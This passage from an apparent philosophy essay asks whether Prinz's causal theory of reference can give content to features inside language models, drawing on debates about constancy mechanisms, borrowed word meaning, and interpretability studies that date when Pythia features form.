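In 2018, Peter Schulte proposed a different solution that applies only to perceptions. He relies on constancy mechanisms, which keep a perception stable while the input to the senses varies. A sheet of white paper looks white in sunlight and in a dim room, although it sends very different amounts of light to the eye. Toads have a similar mechanism for size. An object 1 cm high activates a toad's T5(2) cells when its image on the retina is 2 degrees high, and also when the toad is much closer and the image is 32 degrees high.

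Schulte starts from Neander's theory, on which a perception is about whatever the mechanism behind it has the function of responding to. A mechanism has this function if natural selection favoured it partly because it responded to such things in earlier animals. The theory faces the chain problem because toads could respond to worms only by responding to images of worms, so natural selection favoured both responses. Neander's solution is that the image carries information about the worm, but not the other way round. Schulte objects that this solution can pick out causes too far from the senses. He imagines insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that evolved to snap at red ones because they need potassium. The redness carries information about the potassium, so the toad would see the insect as rich in potassium, whereas Neander thinks that perceptions represent surface properties.

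Schulte argues that with a constancy mechanism, no one type of image is present in all the normal cases, but the small moving object is. The object is therefore the only cause the mechanism has the function of responding to. He recognises that someone could still propose the disjunction "this image or that image or that one", so he adds that a perception represents the most natural of its normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive. If two causes are equally natural, such as the insect's redness and its potassium, the perception represents the more immediate one.

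Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, prefers an older proposal, which Dretske made in 1986. It applies to any mechanism that turns several different inputs into one output, whether they come through one sense or several. A kangaroo rat might detect rattlesnakes by sight and by sound. Its snake state isn't about the sight or the sound in particular, because either one activates it equally well. Constancy mechanisms are a special case, and Garson thinks Schulte gives no reason to restrict the idea to them.

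He also finds the preference for natural causes ad hoc. Dretske excludes the disjunction of inputs on the grounds that some animals can learn new ones. The kangaroo rat might learn to recognise a rattlesnake by its smell, and then by something else, so no finite list of inputs gives the state's content. In Garson's version, the mechanism's function is to respond to whatever signs of snakes the rat learns to use. He thinks immediacy answers a different question. If we are asking whether a toad sees an insect as red or as rich in potassium, we have already agreed that it sees the insect and not an image.

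Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that these criticisms fail and rejects Garson's alternative. Whoever is right about perceptions in general, Dretske's version suits Prinz better, because Schulte is concerned with single perceptions, such as seeing something as white, whereas a concept like John's can draw on several senses and acquire new cues over the years.

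### What the light has in common

Balthazar makes a more serious objection about how constancy mechanisms work. The eye can receive different light from the same white paper, so to arrive at "white" each time, the brain must use something in the light that stays the same.

He illustrates this with a simple mechanism that treats the brightest part of a scene as white. Imagine two surfaces side by side. The white one reflects all the light that falls on it, and the grey one reflects half. What reaches the eye is the illumination multiplied by the share that each surface reflects:

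| Scene | Light on the white surface | Light on the grey surface | Reaches the eye from white | Reaches the eye from grey | Which surface looks white? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | White one |
| Dimmer light | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | White one |
| Uneven light | 3 | 9 | 3 | 4.5 | Grey one |

In the first two scenes, the amount of light from the white surface changes, but it is always the brightest light in view. So every time the animal correctly sees white, light that is brighter than the light around it is also present as a nearer cause. In the uneven scene, the two causes no longer occur together, and the perception follows the light and not the surface. Balthazar argues that if the mechanism evolved in scenes like the first two, it has the function of responding to the pattern of light as much as to the white surface.

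Schulte's preference for natural causes doesn't clearly help. "The brightest light in view" is relational, not disjunctive, and philosophers often treat relations such as distance as perfectly natural. Balthazar adds that a surface's colour may depend on relations too. An electron absorbs light of a given energy only if that energy matches the gap between the electron's energy level and a vacant one. And if we identify the colour with the surface's general tendency to reflect light, very different physical structures can produce that tendency, so the colour may be more disjunctive than "the brightest light in view".

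Real colour vision is much more complicated than this mechanism, but Balthazar's point should apply to any system that has to infer a stable property from varying input. The brain can only work with the input it receives, so whenever it identifies the property correctly, it has used something in that input. How much this matters depends on how varied the inputs are. For a single visual property, the common element may be as simple as relative brightness. The sight, sound and smell of a rattlesnake seem to have nothing comparable in common apart from their connection to rattlesnakes and their effect on the rat. We could define a class of inputs by that effect, but that class would be a strange thing for the rat's state to be about.

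Another worry is that a constancy mechanism may not be enough to make a state represent anything. Arnellos and Moreno (2021) argue in *Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation* that such mechanisms can be a source of error only if the animal uses the resulting state to interact successfully with its surroundings. Prinz's two conditions don't include this requirement. He could add it, and it might favour distant objects, since a toad eats the worm and not the image. But toads use images to catch worms, so he would still have to explain why success depends on representing the worm.

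Covariance as Prinz defines it therefore doesn't solve the chain problem, because it doesn't exclude even one exact image. If he also required the referent to be present on most occasions when the concept is active, he could exclude each exact image, but not the whole class of them. Dretske's idea offers the best way to exclude the class, and it works best for concepts that draw on several senses and keep acquiring new cues. Dretske concedes that it gives no principled answer for an organism with only one way of detecting something, such as a bacterium that finds north with an internal magnet. It works much better for John's concept than for the bacterium's magnet, provided that Prinz can explain what makes John's concept the same one as its cues change. A model trained only on text has only words as input, so its different routes to a dog would have to be different ways of writing about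 dogs.

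## What is the first cause of a concept learned from words?

Most people who have a concept of wombats have never met a wombat, and Prinz grants in *Furnishing the Mind* that many people acquire concepts such as TIGER or WOMBAT from pictures or descriptions. If a concept always referred to its first cause, a child who learned about wombats from a picture book would have a concept of a printed picture.

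Prinz's "first stab" at the problem (p. 252) is that a concept acquired from representations takes the content of those representations. The picture in the book is of a wombat, so the child's concept is of wombats too. The picture caused the concept, but the concept doesn't have to refer to the picture.

This rule relies on the notion of content, which a causal theory isn't supposed to take for granted. Prinz can avoid circularity if every chain of borrowing starts with someone who didn't borrow the concept. For example, somebody saw a wombat, formed a concept that met IC1 and IC2, and then drew the animal or named it. Later learners got their concepts from the drawing or the name.

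It is harder to say which part of a sentence's content a learner's concept takes on. A child might get her concept of wombats from the sentence "Wombats dig long burrows in Australia", which is also about burrows and Australia, but her concept should be about wombats only. Presumably the concept takes on the content of the word that now activates it, and a fuller version of the rule would have to include this.

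### What could cause a feature to form?

Prinz wrote about people, and nobody appears to have applied his theory to language models in print. He might not agree that it extends to their features.

Under the rule for borrowed concepts, a feature can refer to an animal, such as a dog, even when its first cause is a word. Without the rule, we would ask whether dogs or words caused the feature to form, and since only words reach the model, the feature would probably be about words.

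But what counts as the first cause of a feature that is active on text about dogs? It could be the strings of tokens in some early batch, such as "The dog barked at the postman". It could also be a statistical pattern across the whole training text, where "dog" occurs near "barked" and "leash" far more often than chance would predict. Or we could go further back, to the dogs that led people to write the strings. Each answer gives the feature a different standard of correctness, except that borrowing and tracing the text back to dogs usually agree:

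| What we count as the first cause | What the feature would refer to | Is it right to be active on "hot dog"? | Is it right to be active on a story about a spaniel that never uses the word "dog"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings containing "dog" | The word "dog" | Yes | No |
| A pattern in which words like "barked" tend to follow | Text that fits the pattern | Usually not | Usually |
| Dogs that people wrote about | Dogs | No | Yes |
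| Strings containing "dog", whose content the feature borrows | Dogs | No | Yes |

If a cause is something without which the effect wouldn't have happened, the pattern is a better candidate than any one string. The feature would almost certainly have formed without the sentence about the postman, but probably not if someone had replaced each "dog" in the training text with a different random noun. But IC2 requires one member of a kind to have started the concept, and a pattern spread over thousands of strings doesn't appear in training on a single occasion. Prinz would have to count many encounters together as the first cause, which seems reasonable for features, since each change to the weights depends on a whole batch.

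The last two rows of the table differ when writers make mistakes. Suppose a hiker sees a fox at dusk and writes "There was a dog by the river". A fox caused this sentence, but the word "dog" still refers to dogs. The sentence counts towards foxes if we trace the causes of the writing, and towards dogs if the feature borrows the content of the word.

Fiction also gives us a reason to prefer the borrowing rule. If a feature referred to whatever caused the stories it formed from, a feature formed from unicorn stories would refer to tapestries and older stories. On the borrowing rule it has no referent, because the word "unicorn" has none. A feature can still borrow a referent from fiction when the word has one, as "London" does in a Sherlock Holmes story, although the events in the story never happened.

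### Why a "dog" feature might be about the word

A feature can borrow content only from a string that has content. Some features respond to fragments such as "-ans", which ends "Romans", "beans" and "plans" but has no meaning of its own. A feature that formed from this fragment can't borrow content, but it can still meet Prinz's ordinary conditions, because "-ans" reliably activates it and occurrences of "-ans" caused it to form. So it refers to the string "-ans". This result is reasonable, since strings are real and are the only things a text-trained model is directly exposed to.

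But the same reasoning applies to "dog". The string "dog" reliably activates the dog feature, and occurrences of that string helped the feature form. Why should this feature borrow its content from the word, when the other feature refers to the string?

A concept can be of the word "dog" rather than of dogs, even though the word has a meaning. A typesetter who searches a manuscript for every "dog", for example, is using a concept of the word. The child with the picture book has a concept of the animal, because she would apply it to an animal at the zoo and not to the letters on its sign. A model that only ever receives text can't be tested for this difference in the same way.

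Perhaps a learner borrows a word's content only if she intends to use the word as other people do. Philosophers have discussed this possibility at length, but mostly in relation to the words that language models write rather than the features inside them.

### Do the words that models write refer?

The debate draws on Kripke's account of names, in which each speaker picks up a name from earlier speakers, in a chain that leads back to something like a baptism.

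Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this idea to a student called Luke. All he has read about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the result. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano. His only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel, so his word is connected to Peano by the history of the name and not by that belief. If ants happened to leave a trail in the shape of the same sentence, the trail wouldn't be about anybody.

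A model might learn from the sentence Luke read and produce the same false claim. A common objection to saying that the model refers to Peano is that it has received only strings of symbols, and the form of a string doesn't determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings have a history of being used to refer, and that a speaker doesn't need access to this history. Luke refers to Peano even though he is wrong about the history of the name.

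They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. They think the remaining question is whether a model belongs to a linguistic community that uses the name for Peano. One possible test is whether it draws the usual inferences, for example from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". They expect models to do well, since models learn connections between words from text.

They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the outside world only through text on a screen. If he learned to write fluent messages, they think most people would accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano. I agree. His case is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference, but because he has a human mind, it doesn't help us decide whether a model lacks something else that reference requires.

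Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that history alone can't determine what a word refers to. History can explain why our word "water" refers to H₂O and not to Twin Earth's XYZ. It can't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because oxygen was involved whenever H₂O was, including at any baptism.

Ostertag considers whether ordinary speakers could defer to chemists, who might use "water" only for pure samples of H₂O. But chemists' use of the word varies too. A chemist who asks for warm water to heat a reaction will accept a normal mixture of isotopes, while one running an isotope-sensitive experiment may not.

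This is the qua problem again, applied to a public word. It seems to me a strong objection to the view that history is sufficient, but a weaker one to Prinz's borrowing rule. A learner who borrows the content of "water" doesn't have to separate H₂O from oxygen, because earlier speakers have already done so. Prinz still has to explain how they did it, perhaps with something like Dretske's rust test.

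Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* also uses a causal theory of reference to argue that models can use names and kind terms with their usual reference. *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025) calls this strategy needlessly controversial, and Koch has since defended it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects the claim that a model's words belong to human chains of communication, but argues that those words can still refer derivatively, through the intentions behind the model's design.

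### Does borrowing a word require an intention?

Kripke thought that a chain of use needs intentions. As Ostertag points out, he wrote that people who learn a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Putnam similarly required speakers who use words like "water" to intend to refer to the same kind of stuff as other speakers do.

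Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish several versions of this requirement. The strongest is that speakers must intend a word to refer to whatever fits their beliefs about its referent. Luke is a counterexample, because on this version he would be referring to Gödel. A weaker version is that speakers must intend a word to refer to whatever it refers to in their community. If they had to think this explicitly, small children couldn't refer to anything. That leaves an implicit intention to follow the community, which a child can have but an ant can't. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have one, but warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

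*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that models can't plausibly have the right intentions and that deference can't substitute for those intentions. Cases like Luke's don't make intentions unnecessary, because someone can intend to refer to Peano while knowing nothing about him. Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, argues instead that words get their meaning both from the speaker's beliefs and intentions and from the language itself. She thinks human speech draws on both sources, while a model's output draws only on the language.

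If borrowing does require an intention, the case that features borrow is weaker than the case that output words do. Kripke places the intention at the moment of learning. A finished model might have something like an intention when it writes "Peano", but many features may form while the model is still poor at predicting the next token, and it is hard to see what could count as an intention at that stage. Pepp's second source of meaning doesn't help either, because a feature isn't a word in a public language such as English.

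Prinz doesn't mention intentions in his rule, and he has a reason not to add them. An intention to use "wombat" as other people do is a thought about a word and its users, so he would first have to explain that thought's content. This may be possible for adults, who already have plenty of concepts. But it would be simpler to say that learners defer if they adjust their use of a word to match other people's.

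Training does something similar at every step, but its standard is the words people write, whether or not they are right. If the training text credits Peano with Gödel's proof, a model that predicts "Peano" has a lower loss on that sentence than one that predicts "Gödel". Luke would presumably accept a logician's correction because he wants to know what Peano did, but for a model in pretraining, a correction is more text to predict.

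Training makes models defer to people's usage, which is weaker than deferring to them about what their words refer to. Prinz could accept the weaker kind of deference as sufficient, but he would still need to distinguish between a feature that inherits the meaning of "dog" and one that detects the word, since the same training could produce either.

### Baggio and Murphy's internalist reply

Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position, which holds that reference depends on speakers' minds. They think words don't refer by themselves, but that people use them to refer, which takes intentions and a model of the world. On their view, even a human speaker can't refer to anything with "lion" alone, but can with "that lion".

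Baggio and Murphy also argue that causal chains suit only a small part of language. A chain might lead from "Peano" back to Peano, but it is unclear where one would lead from "democracy" or "love". Words such as "here" and "us" depend on who is speaking and where, and a language model has no obvious location. Tokens also don't always correspond to units with a history of use. For example, the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, splits the word "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", although people don't use "lessness" to describe anything.

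This limits conclusions about features in general, since many are active on grammar, fragments or abstract subjects. It doesn't count against borrowing in the cases where Prinz's theory works best, such as tigers and wombats. A feature can also combine evidence from several tokens, so a word split by the tokeniser may still have its own feature.

Baggio and Murphy's most useful example for thinking about features is a model trained on ant trails that accidentally spell English sentences. They think it is fairly obvious that nothing of philosophical interest would follow if this model became as accurate and fluent as one trained on Wikipedia. But Mandelkern and Linzen could use the same case to support their view, because the two models' training texts would have different histories.

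If the ants had produced exactly the same strings as Wikipedia, and training otherwise went the same way, the two models would have the same weights and features. Under the borrowing rule, a feature of the Wikipedia model could refer to dogs, but its exact counterpart in the ant model could not, because the ants' "dog" has no content to borrow. No sparse autoencoder or crosscoder could detect this difference, so we would have to know who or what produced the training text.

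Baggio and Murphy doubt that language models can refer to things, but they still want to be able to call a model's statements true or false. If a model summarises a physics article, they suggest, its summary can be about electrons even though the model can't refer to electrons. The summary has the same subject as it would if a person had written it. This is a sensible way to treat output, but it relies on human language to supply the subject. A feature isn't part of that language, so we can't extend the approach directly to features.

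### From output words to internal features

The word "Peano" in a photocopy of Luke's message still refers to Peano, but the photocopier has no internal state about him. A model could similarly copy the name from a user's question without having a feature for Peano. So even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right about output words, we can't conclude that any particular feature refers to the same things as those words.

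Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, discuss internal representations as well as output. They distinguish five things that people call grounding:

- **Referential:** a link to things in the world.
- **Sensorimotor:** a link to representations of perception and movement.
- **Relational:** links to other words.
- **Communicative:** a shared understanding between speakers.
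- **Epistemic:** a link to a store of knowledge.

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect representations to more representations. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the relevant notion but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a representation refers to something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and has a history of learning or selection that gives it a function connected with it. They argue that text can provide the information. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know about it only from others, yet their thoughts are about uranium. A language model adds another link to the same chain of testimony.

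The required history is harder to supply because the model's immediate function in pretraining is to predict the next token, and its success depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this is enough for referential grounding. Their main solution is fine-tuning, the later stage in which people rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true. If training strengthens an internal state because it helps the model give true answers, the state's success depends on facts about the world.

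This solution fits Prinz's theory badly because fine-tuning comes too late. Suppose a dog feature forms in pretraining, and fine-tuning then strengthens it because it helps the model answer questions about dogs correctly. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, the feature could come to be about dogs during fine-tuning. On Prinz's theory, fine-tuning could give it new content only by turning it into a new concept.

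In a later summary of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough in domains with strict rules, such as board games. A model that learns only to predict legal moves may develop internal states that track the positions of the pieces, because those positions determine which moves are legal. Dogs also influence the patterns in text, since "barked" follows "dog" partly because dogs bark. But this link is much looser than the one between a board and its legal moves, because no rule makes people describe dogs accurately, and people also write about dogs that talk.

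Adding pictures or sound wouldn't remove the difficulty. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records everything a person perceives and does, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of such recordings. The model would still learn from recordings rather than from direct contact with the things recorded. On Prinz's account, a recording of a dog would presumably play the same role as the picture of a wombat in the child's book.

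Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that some features have "alien" contents that don't match human concepts, because what helps a model predict text may not be what people find worth naming. The borrowing rule can't account for such contents, since a feature that forms from a pattern nobody has a word for may have no human content to borrow. It would have to get its content from Prinz's ordinary conditions, as the "-ans" feature does, and would then most likely be about the text itself.

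## When does a feature in a language model begin to exist?

To find what first caused a feature, we need to know when it began to exist. John's monarch concept began on one afternoon, but we can only place a feature's beginning somewhere between a checkpoint that lacks it and the next one, which has it. Pythia's checkpoints include steps 512 and 1,000 but none in between, and each training step uses about 2 million tokens. If a feature appears between these two checkpoints, anything in about a billion tokens of text could have started it.

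When a feature begins to exist also depends on what we count as the same feature, because a feature can keep its firing profile while its direction changes. If we identify features by their firing profiles, some exist before training begins. This is a problem for Prinz because a feature that exists before the model has processed any text seems to have no first cause.

### Features that form around step 1,000

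Ge and colleagues trained their crosscoders on 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. They used activations from a middle layer in each of two Pythia models, one with 160 million weights and one with 6.9 billion. Their largest crosscoder had 98,304 features.

To check that decoder norms measure how strongly a feature is present, they trained a simple classifier for each feature at each checkpoint to predict from that checkpoint's activations whether the feature was active. The classifiers made more errors where the decoder norm was small (average correlation −0.87). The norm is therefore a good guide to whether a checkpoint's activations contain the information that the feature stands for, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

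Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present at step 0, when the weights were still random. They weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then gradually faded. The others were almost absent at first, began to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at different later steps. Some of these grew slowly and some appeared abruptly.

Most features that formed during training lasted for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. That is close to the maximum of 66% for a feature that forms at step 1,000, because only 21 of the checkpoints are from that step or later.

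More complex features tend to peak later, but the link is fairly weak. When Ge and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features, the ratings correlated at 0.31 with the training step at which each feature peaked. The order is clearer in a grammatical task. To continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are" rather than "is", a model has to match the verb to "teachers". Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk". Removing a few dozen of the most important features was enough to disrupt the model's choice of verb, so these features affect its predictions.

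The starting point of about step 1,000 seems robust. Ge and colleagues found it again in two models of the smaller size with different random starting weights, in a GPT-2 model trained at Stanford, and when they used only half as many checkpoints. But in the first two layers of the smaller model, most features existed from the start of training.

Ge and colleagues also report that a feature's direction before step 1,000 is nearly perpendicular to its direction afterwards, and that it rotates more slowly from then on. This may be weak evidence that features change direction, because the measurement covers features that hardly exist before step 1,000. The smaller model's activations have 768 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically within about 0.04 of zero. An early direction that was pure noise would therefore also look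 perpendicular to the later one.

### What the model learns first

The training loss drops rapidly before step 1,000, so the model must be learning something while few new features form in its middle layers. Ge and colleagues suggest that it is learning how often each token occurs and how often it follows each other token. They compared the model's predictions, P, with these frequencies, Q, by calculating the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

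KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The sum covers every token x, and the divergence is zero only if the predictions match the frequencies exactly. Suppose "the" follows a certain word 90% of the time and "a" follows it the other 10%. A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has a divergence of 0.51 (using natural logarithms), and one that predicts 0.85 and 0.15 has a divergence of about 0.01. In both Pythia models, the divergence fell quickly to a low value for both single tokens and pairs. Over the same period, the loss came close to the lowest value a model could reach from these frequencies alone.

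In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) had already found the same order in four types of model. They tracked how well each model predicted 611 words from a checklist of young children's vocabulary. The models' predictions first approached the frequencies of single tokens, then those of token pairs, and then moved away from both as the models became more accurate.

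An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, roughly 1 in 30,000 in this study. The word "lollipop", for example, is rarer than that, so one of the models got worse at predicting it as the model learned the true frequencies. If the model had been learning only where "lollipop" tends to appear, its predictions should have improved from the start.

A word's frequency accounted for more than 90% of the variation in when the models learned it, but only about 1% of the variation in when children learned it. "A", "and" and "the" were among the first words that the models learned, whereas children's first words included "ball" and "dog". Children also learned words for concrete things earlier than other words, but the models did not. Chang and Bergen take this as evidence that children rely on seeing, touching and interacting, which a model trained on text can't do.

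Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, found a similar stage with a different method. They trained a two-layer model with about 3 million weights and estimated, throughout training, how freely its weights could vary without raising the loss. They set the boundaries between stages where this estimate briefly levelled off. The first stage ended at step 900, around when the model's predictions most closely matched the frequencies of token pairs. In the next stage, the model learned common sequences of three and four tokens.

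Hoogland and colleagues found this boundary without looking at token frequencies, which makes it more likely that the early stage is real. But the similarity between steps 900 and 1,000 means little, because the models differ in size and in how much text each step covers. Hoogland and colleagues also don't claim that every model goes through these stages.

These measurements concern the predictions of a whole model, so they leave open whether features are already forming inside it. They also make a feature's first cause harder to identify. If a feature for text about dogs forms at step 1,500, the model has already adjusted to how often "dog" occurs and which words follow it. Text from before the feature existed may have helped to cause it, just as John may have learned to notice wings from other butterflies before he ever saw a monarch.

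### Fifty lasting features

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) give earlier dates for some features. They fitted separate sparse autoencoders to four layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, at each of seven checkpoints: steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000.

To decide which features persisted from one checkpoint to the next, they ran the same 20,000 tokens through both checkpoints and calculated the correlation between the firing profiles of each pair of features. An algorithm paired the features one to one to maximize the total correlation, and they accepted pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. This is a fairly loose standard, since at a correlation of 0.5 one profile accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other.

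Stecher and colleagues were most interested in features they could follow through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 of these in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one. By step 1,000, 37 of the smaller model's features (73%) and 29 of the larger model's (59%) were already present. The smaller model still predicted poorly at that point, with a loss above 5, compared with about 2.9 at the end of training.

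These percentages cover only lasting features, so they can't be used to estimate how many features in general form by step 1,000. In the smaller model, 51 of the 2,408 features active at the end of training were lasting, or about 2%. The definition also favours early features. A feature that first appeared at step 80,000 could not qualify, because only three checkpoints remained. Stecher and colleagues point out that if they require a feature to be present at all six checkpoints, 37 remain and all of them date from step 1,000 or earlier. But the stricter definition guarantees those early dates, since step 1,000 is one of the six checkpoints.

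The use of separate autoencoders is another reason for caution. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared the features of autoencoders trained on different amounts of data from the same model with those of a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder, only 2% of the features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Stecher and colleagues trained each of their main autoencoders on at most about 256,000 tokens.

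The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because Ghosh and colleagues matched features by direction and Stecher and colleagues matched them by firing profile. Still, a feature that seems to begin at step 10,000 may have existed at step 1,000 without the autoencoder finding it. Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis on models with other random starting weights, and the number of lasting features varied by no more than 12%, which supports the count more than it supports the estimate of when any one feature began.

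### Firing profiles settle before directions

At step 1,000, the lasting features already had firing profiles close to their final ones. Their directions were still almost unrelated to the final ones and moved toward them over the rest of training.

Early firing profiles help predict which features will last. Given one feature that lasted and one that didn't, a classifier using only information from step 1,000 scored the lasting one higher about 80% of the time. It was much worse at picking out the lasting features from the whole set. In the smaller model, only 4 of the 37 features it rated most likely to last did so, but random choice would have found fewer than one on average.

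Stecher and colleagues also removed whole groups of features from the finished models and measured how much the loss rose:

| Features removed | Rise in loss, smaller model | Rise in loss, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting features | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Similarly broad features that did not last | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Narrow features | −0.01 | 0.24 |

The lasting features seem to matter more than the others, but in the smaller model the uncertainty ranges for the first two groups overlap. The features that look most like concepts also contribute little to this result. In the smaller model, 19 of the 51 lasting features were hard to interpret, and many of them activated on damaged characters or fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text. Removing these 19 alone raised the loss by 0.91. Removing the other 32, which included features for word endings and for phrases that link sentences, raised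 it by only 0.001.

Stecher and colleagues also replaced the directions of the lasting features in the finished models with the directions those features had at step 1,000. The loss rose by 0.96 in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one, slightly more than when they removed the features. A feature may therefore be active on almost the same text at step 1,000 as at the end of training, but the finished model can't use it in its early direction.

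### Different dates for the same feature

One of the lasting features in the smaller model is active on words such as "Although", "Despite" and "However" at the start of a sentence. Suppose that a feature like this was weakly active before training and then developed as the lasting features typically did. We could give it at least three birth dates:

| What we require of the early feature | When the feature begins |
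|---|---|
| Weak activity that leads on to the later feature | Step 0 |
| A firing profile close to the final one | By step 1,000 |
| A direction close to the final one | Some time after step 1,000 |

*Learning to Read Out* provides further evidence that dating features by their directions gives late dates. It studies the weights that turn Pythia-160M's last activations into predictions. An autoencoder fitted to these weights at the final checkpoint described that checkpoint well but failed on early ones. If we looked for the final directions in an early model, we would therefore think many features had not yet formed.

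Crosscoders allow a feature's direction to change, but the birth dates they give may still depend on the crosscoder's size. Ge and colleagues found three features that were all active on long passages of repeated text, each during a different period of training. Larger crosscoders produced more features of this kind. Ge and colleagues suggest that the firing profile had changed slightly between periods, and that a large crosscoder had room to list each version separately. A small crosscoder would then give one feature with an early birth date, whereas a large one would give several with different dates.

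For Prinz's purposes, a feature's firing profile is a better guide than its direction to when it begins to exist. He identifies a concept with a detector, and covariance depends on what activates the detector. If a person's dog concept gradually shifted to different neurons but still responded to the same things, we wouldn't say she had acquired a new concept. A feature's direction is more like which neurons the concept uses. Direction still affects when the rest of the model can use the feature, and we might hesitate to call something a concept if nothing else in the system responded to it. A firing profile can also change gradually, which raises the separate question of when a changed feature becomes a new one.

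### Features in a network that has learned nothing

Some of the lasting features seem, from their firing profiles, to predate training. Stecher and colleagues report that about 31% of the lasting features in the larger model, and between 35% and 40% in the smaller one, were already weakly active at step 0. The weights at step 0 are random, which raises the question of what these features could be.

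Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted sparse autoencoders to trained Pythia models and to versions with random weights, including the real step-0 weights from before training. A language model described each feature based on examples of text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples had activated the feature. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, although the gap was wider for the smallest models.

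We can explain much of this without supposing that a random network understands anything. Even before training, a model gives each token its own list of numbers and uses the same list whenever the token occurs. Suppose that these inputs are combinations of a few ingredients, so that x = Dz, where z is the list of how strongly each ingredient is present. If a random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is

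Wx = (WD)z

The ingredients now have new directions, the columns of WD, but z is unchanged. An autoencoder may therefore be able to recover the ingredients from the random layer's output. Real layers also perform operations other than multiplication, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that similar structure can survive them. When they gave a token a new random list of numbers each time it occurred, the descriptions became almost useless.

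The features in random models were also simpler. Most were active on only one or a few tokens, and they didn't become less specific in deeper layers, as features in trained models did. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) similarly reports that features for single tokens are typically present from the first checkpoints, while features for broader concepts emerge gradually. Heap and colleagues argue that an accurate description of a feature doesn't show that training produced it, but they don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing more in a trained model than in a random one.

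A step-0 feature for the token "century" can still meet Prinz's covariance condition. The string "century" reliably activates it, and would do so in nearby worlds where the model had the same feature. It is less clear how the feature could meet his incipient-cause condition.

### Can an innate representation have a first cause?

The same problem arises for people. Suppose evolution has given babies an innate representation of faces. A baby would then have this representation before seeing any face, so no face in the baby's life could have caused it to form, and it is unclear what its incipient cause could be.

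As an empiricist, Prinz can deny that any concepts are innate, since he thinks people form them by copying perceptual representations. But the representations we copy may be innate, and a representation of an edge or a colour also seems to be about something. We could similarly say that step-0 features are not concepts, because the rest of the model hasn't yet learned to use them. This seems right for step 0, but it leaves open what the first cause of these features is once the model starts using them.

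Prinz's own definition suggests another answer, because it concerns what caused the first tokenings of a concept, not what caused the concept to form. The first face that activates a baby's innate representation could therefore be that representation's incipient cause. A step-0 feature is first tokened when the model processes its first training text that contains "century", so its incipient cause would be an occurrence of that string.

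This answer works less well for a lasting feature that is only weakly active at step 0. Suppose the feature for "Although" and "However" first became active on a stray comma. Commas would meet the first-cause condition but not the covariance condition, because they don't reliably activate the mature feature. Words that open sentences would meet only the covariance condition, so the feature would refer to nothing. Prinz writes of first tokenings in the plural, so he could count a longer early period that included some of those words. But he would then have to say when that period ends, which is the difficulty Fodor raised for Dretske's learning period.

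A third option is to look further back for the cause. Faces affected which of our ancestors survived, and so helped to produce the baby's innate representation, even though the baby had never seen one. A language model has no ancestors in this sense, and its starting weights are random. But developers usually build its tokeniser by finding which strings are common in a large body of text. "Century" has its own token because it occurred often enough, so occurrences of the string helped to produce the step-0 feature.

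This again makes the feature about the string. It would be hard to argue that the feature inherits the word's meaning, because the procedure that gives "century" its own token treats it the same way as a meaningless fragment such as "-ans".

### Swampman

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, has no history, but he walks and talks as Davidson would. If Davidson has a concept of monarch butterflies, Swampman has a detector that responds to them too, although he has never seen one and has no ancestors who did.

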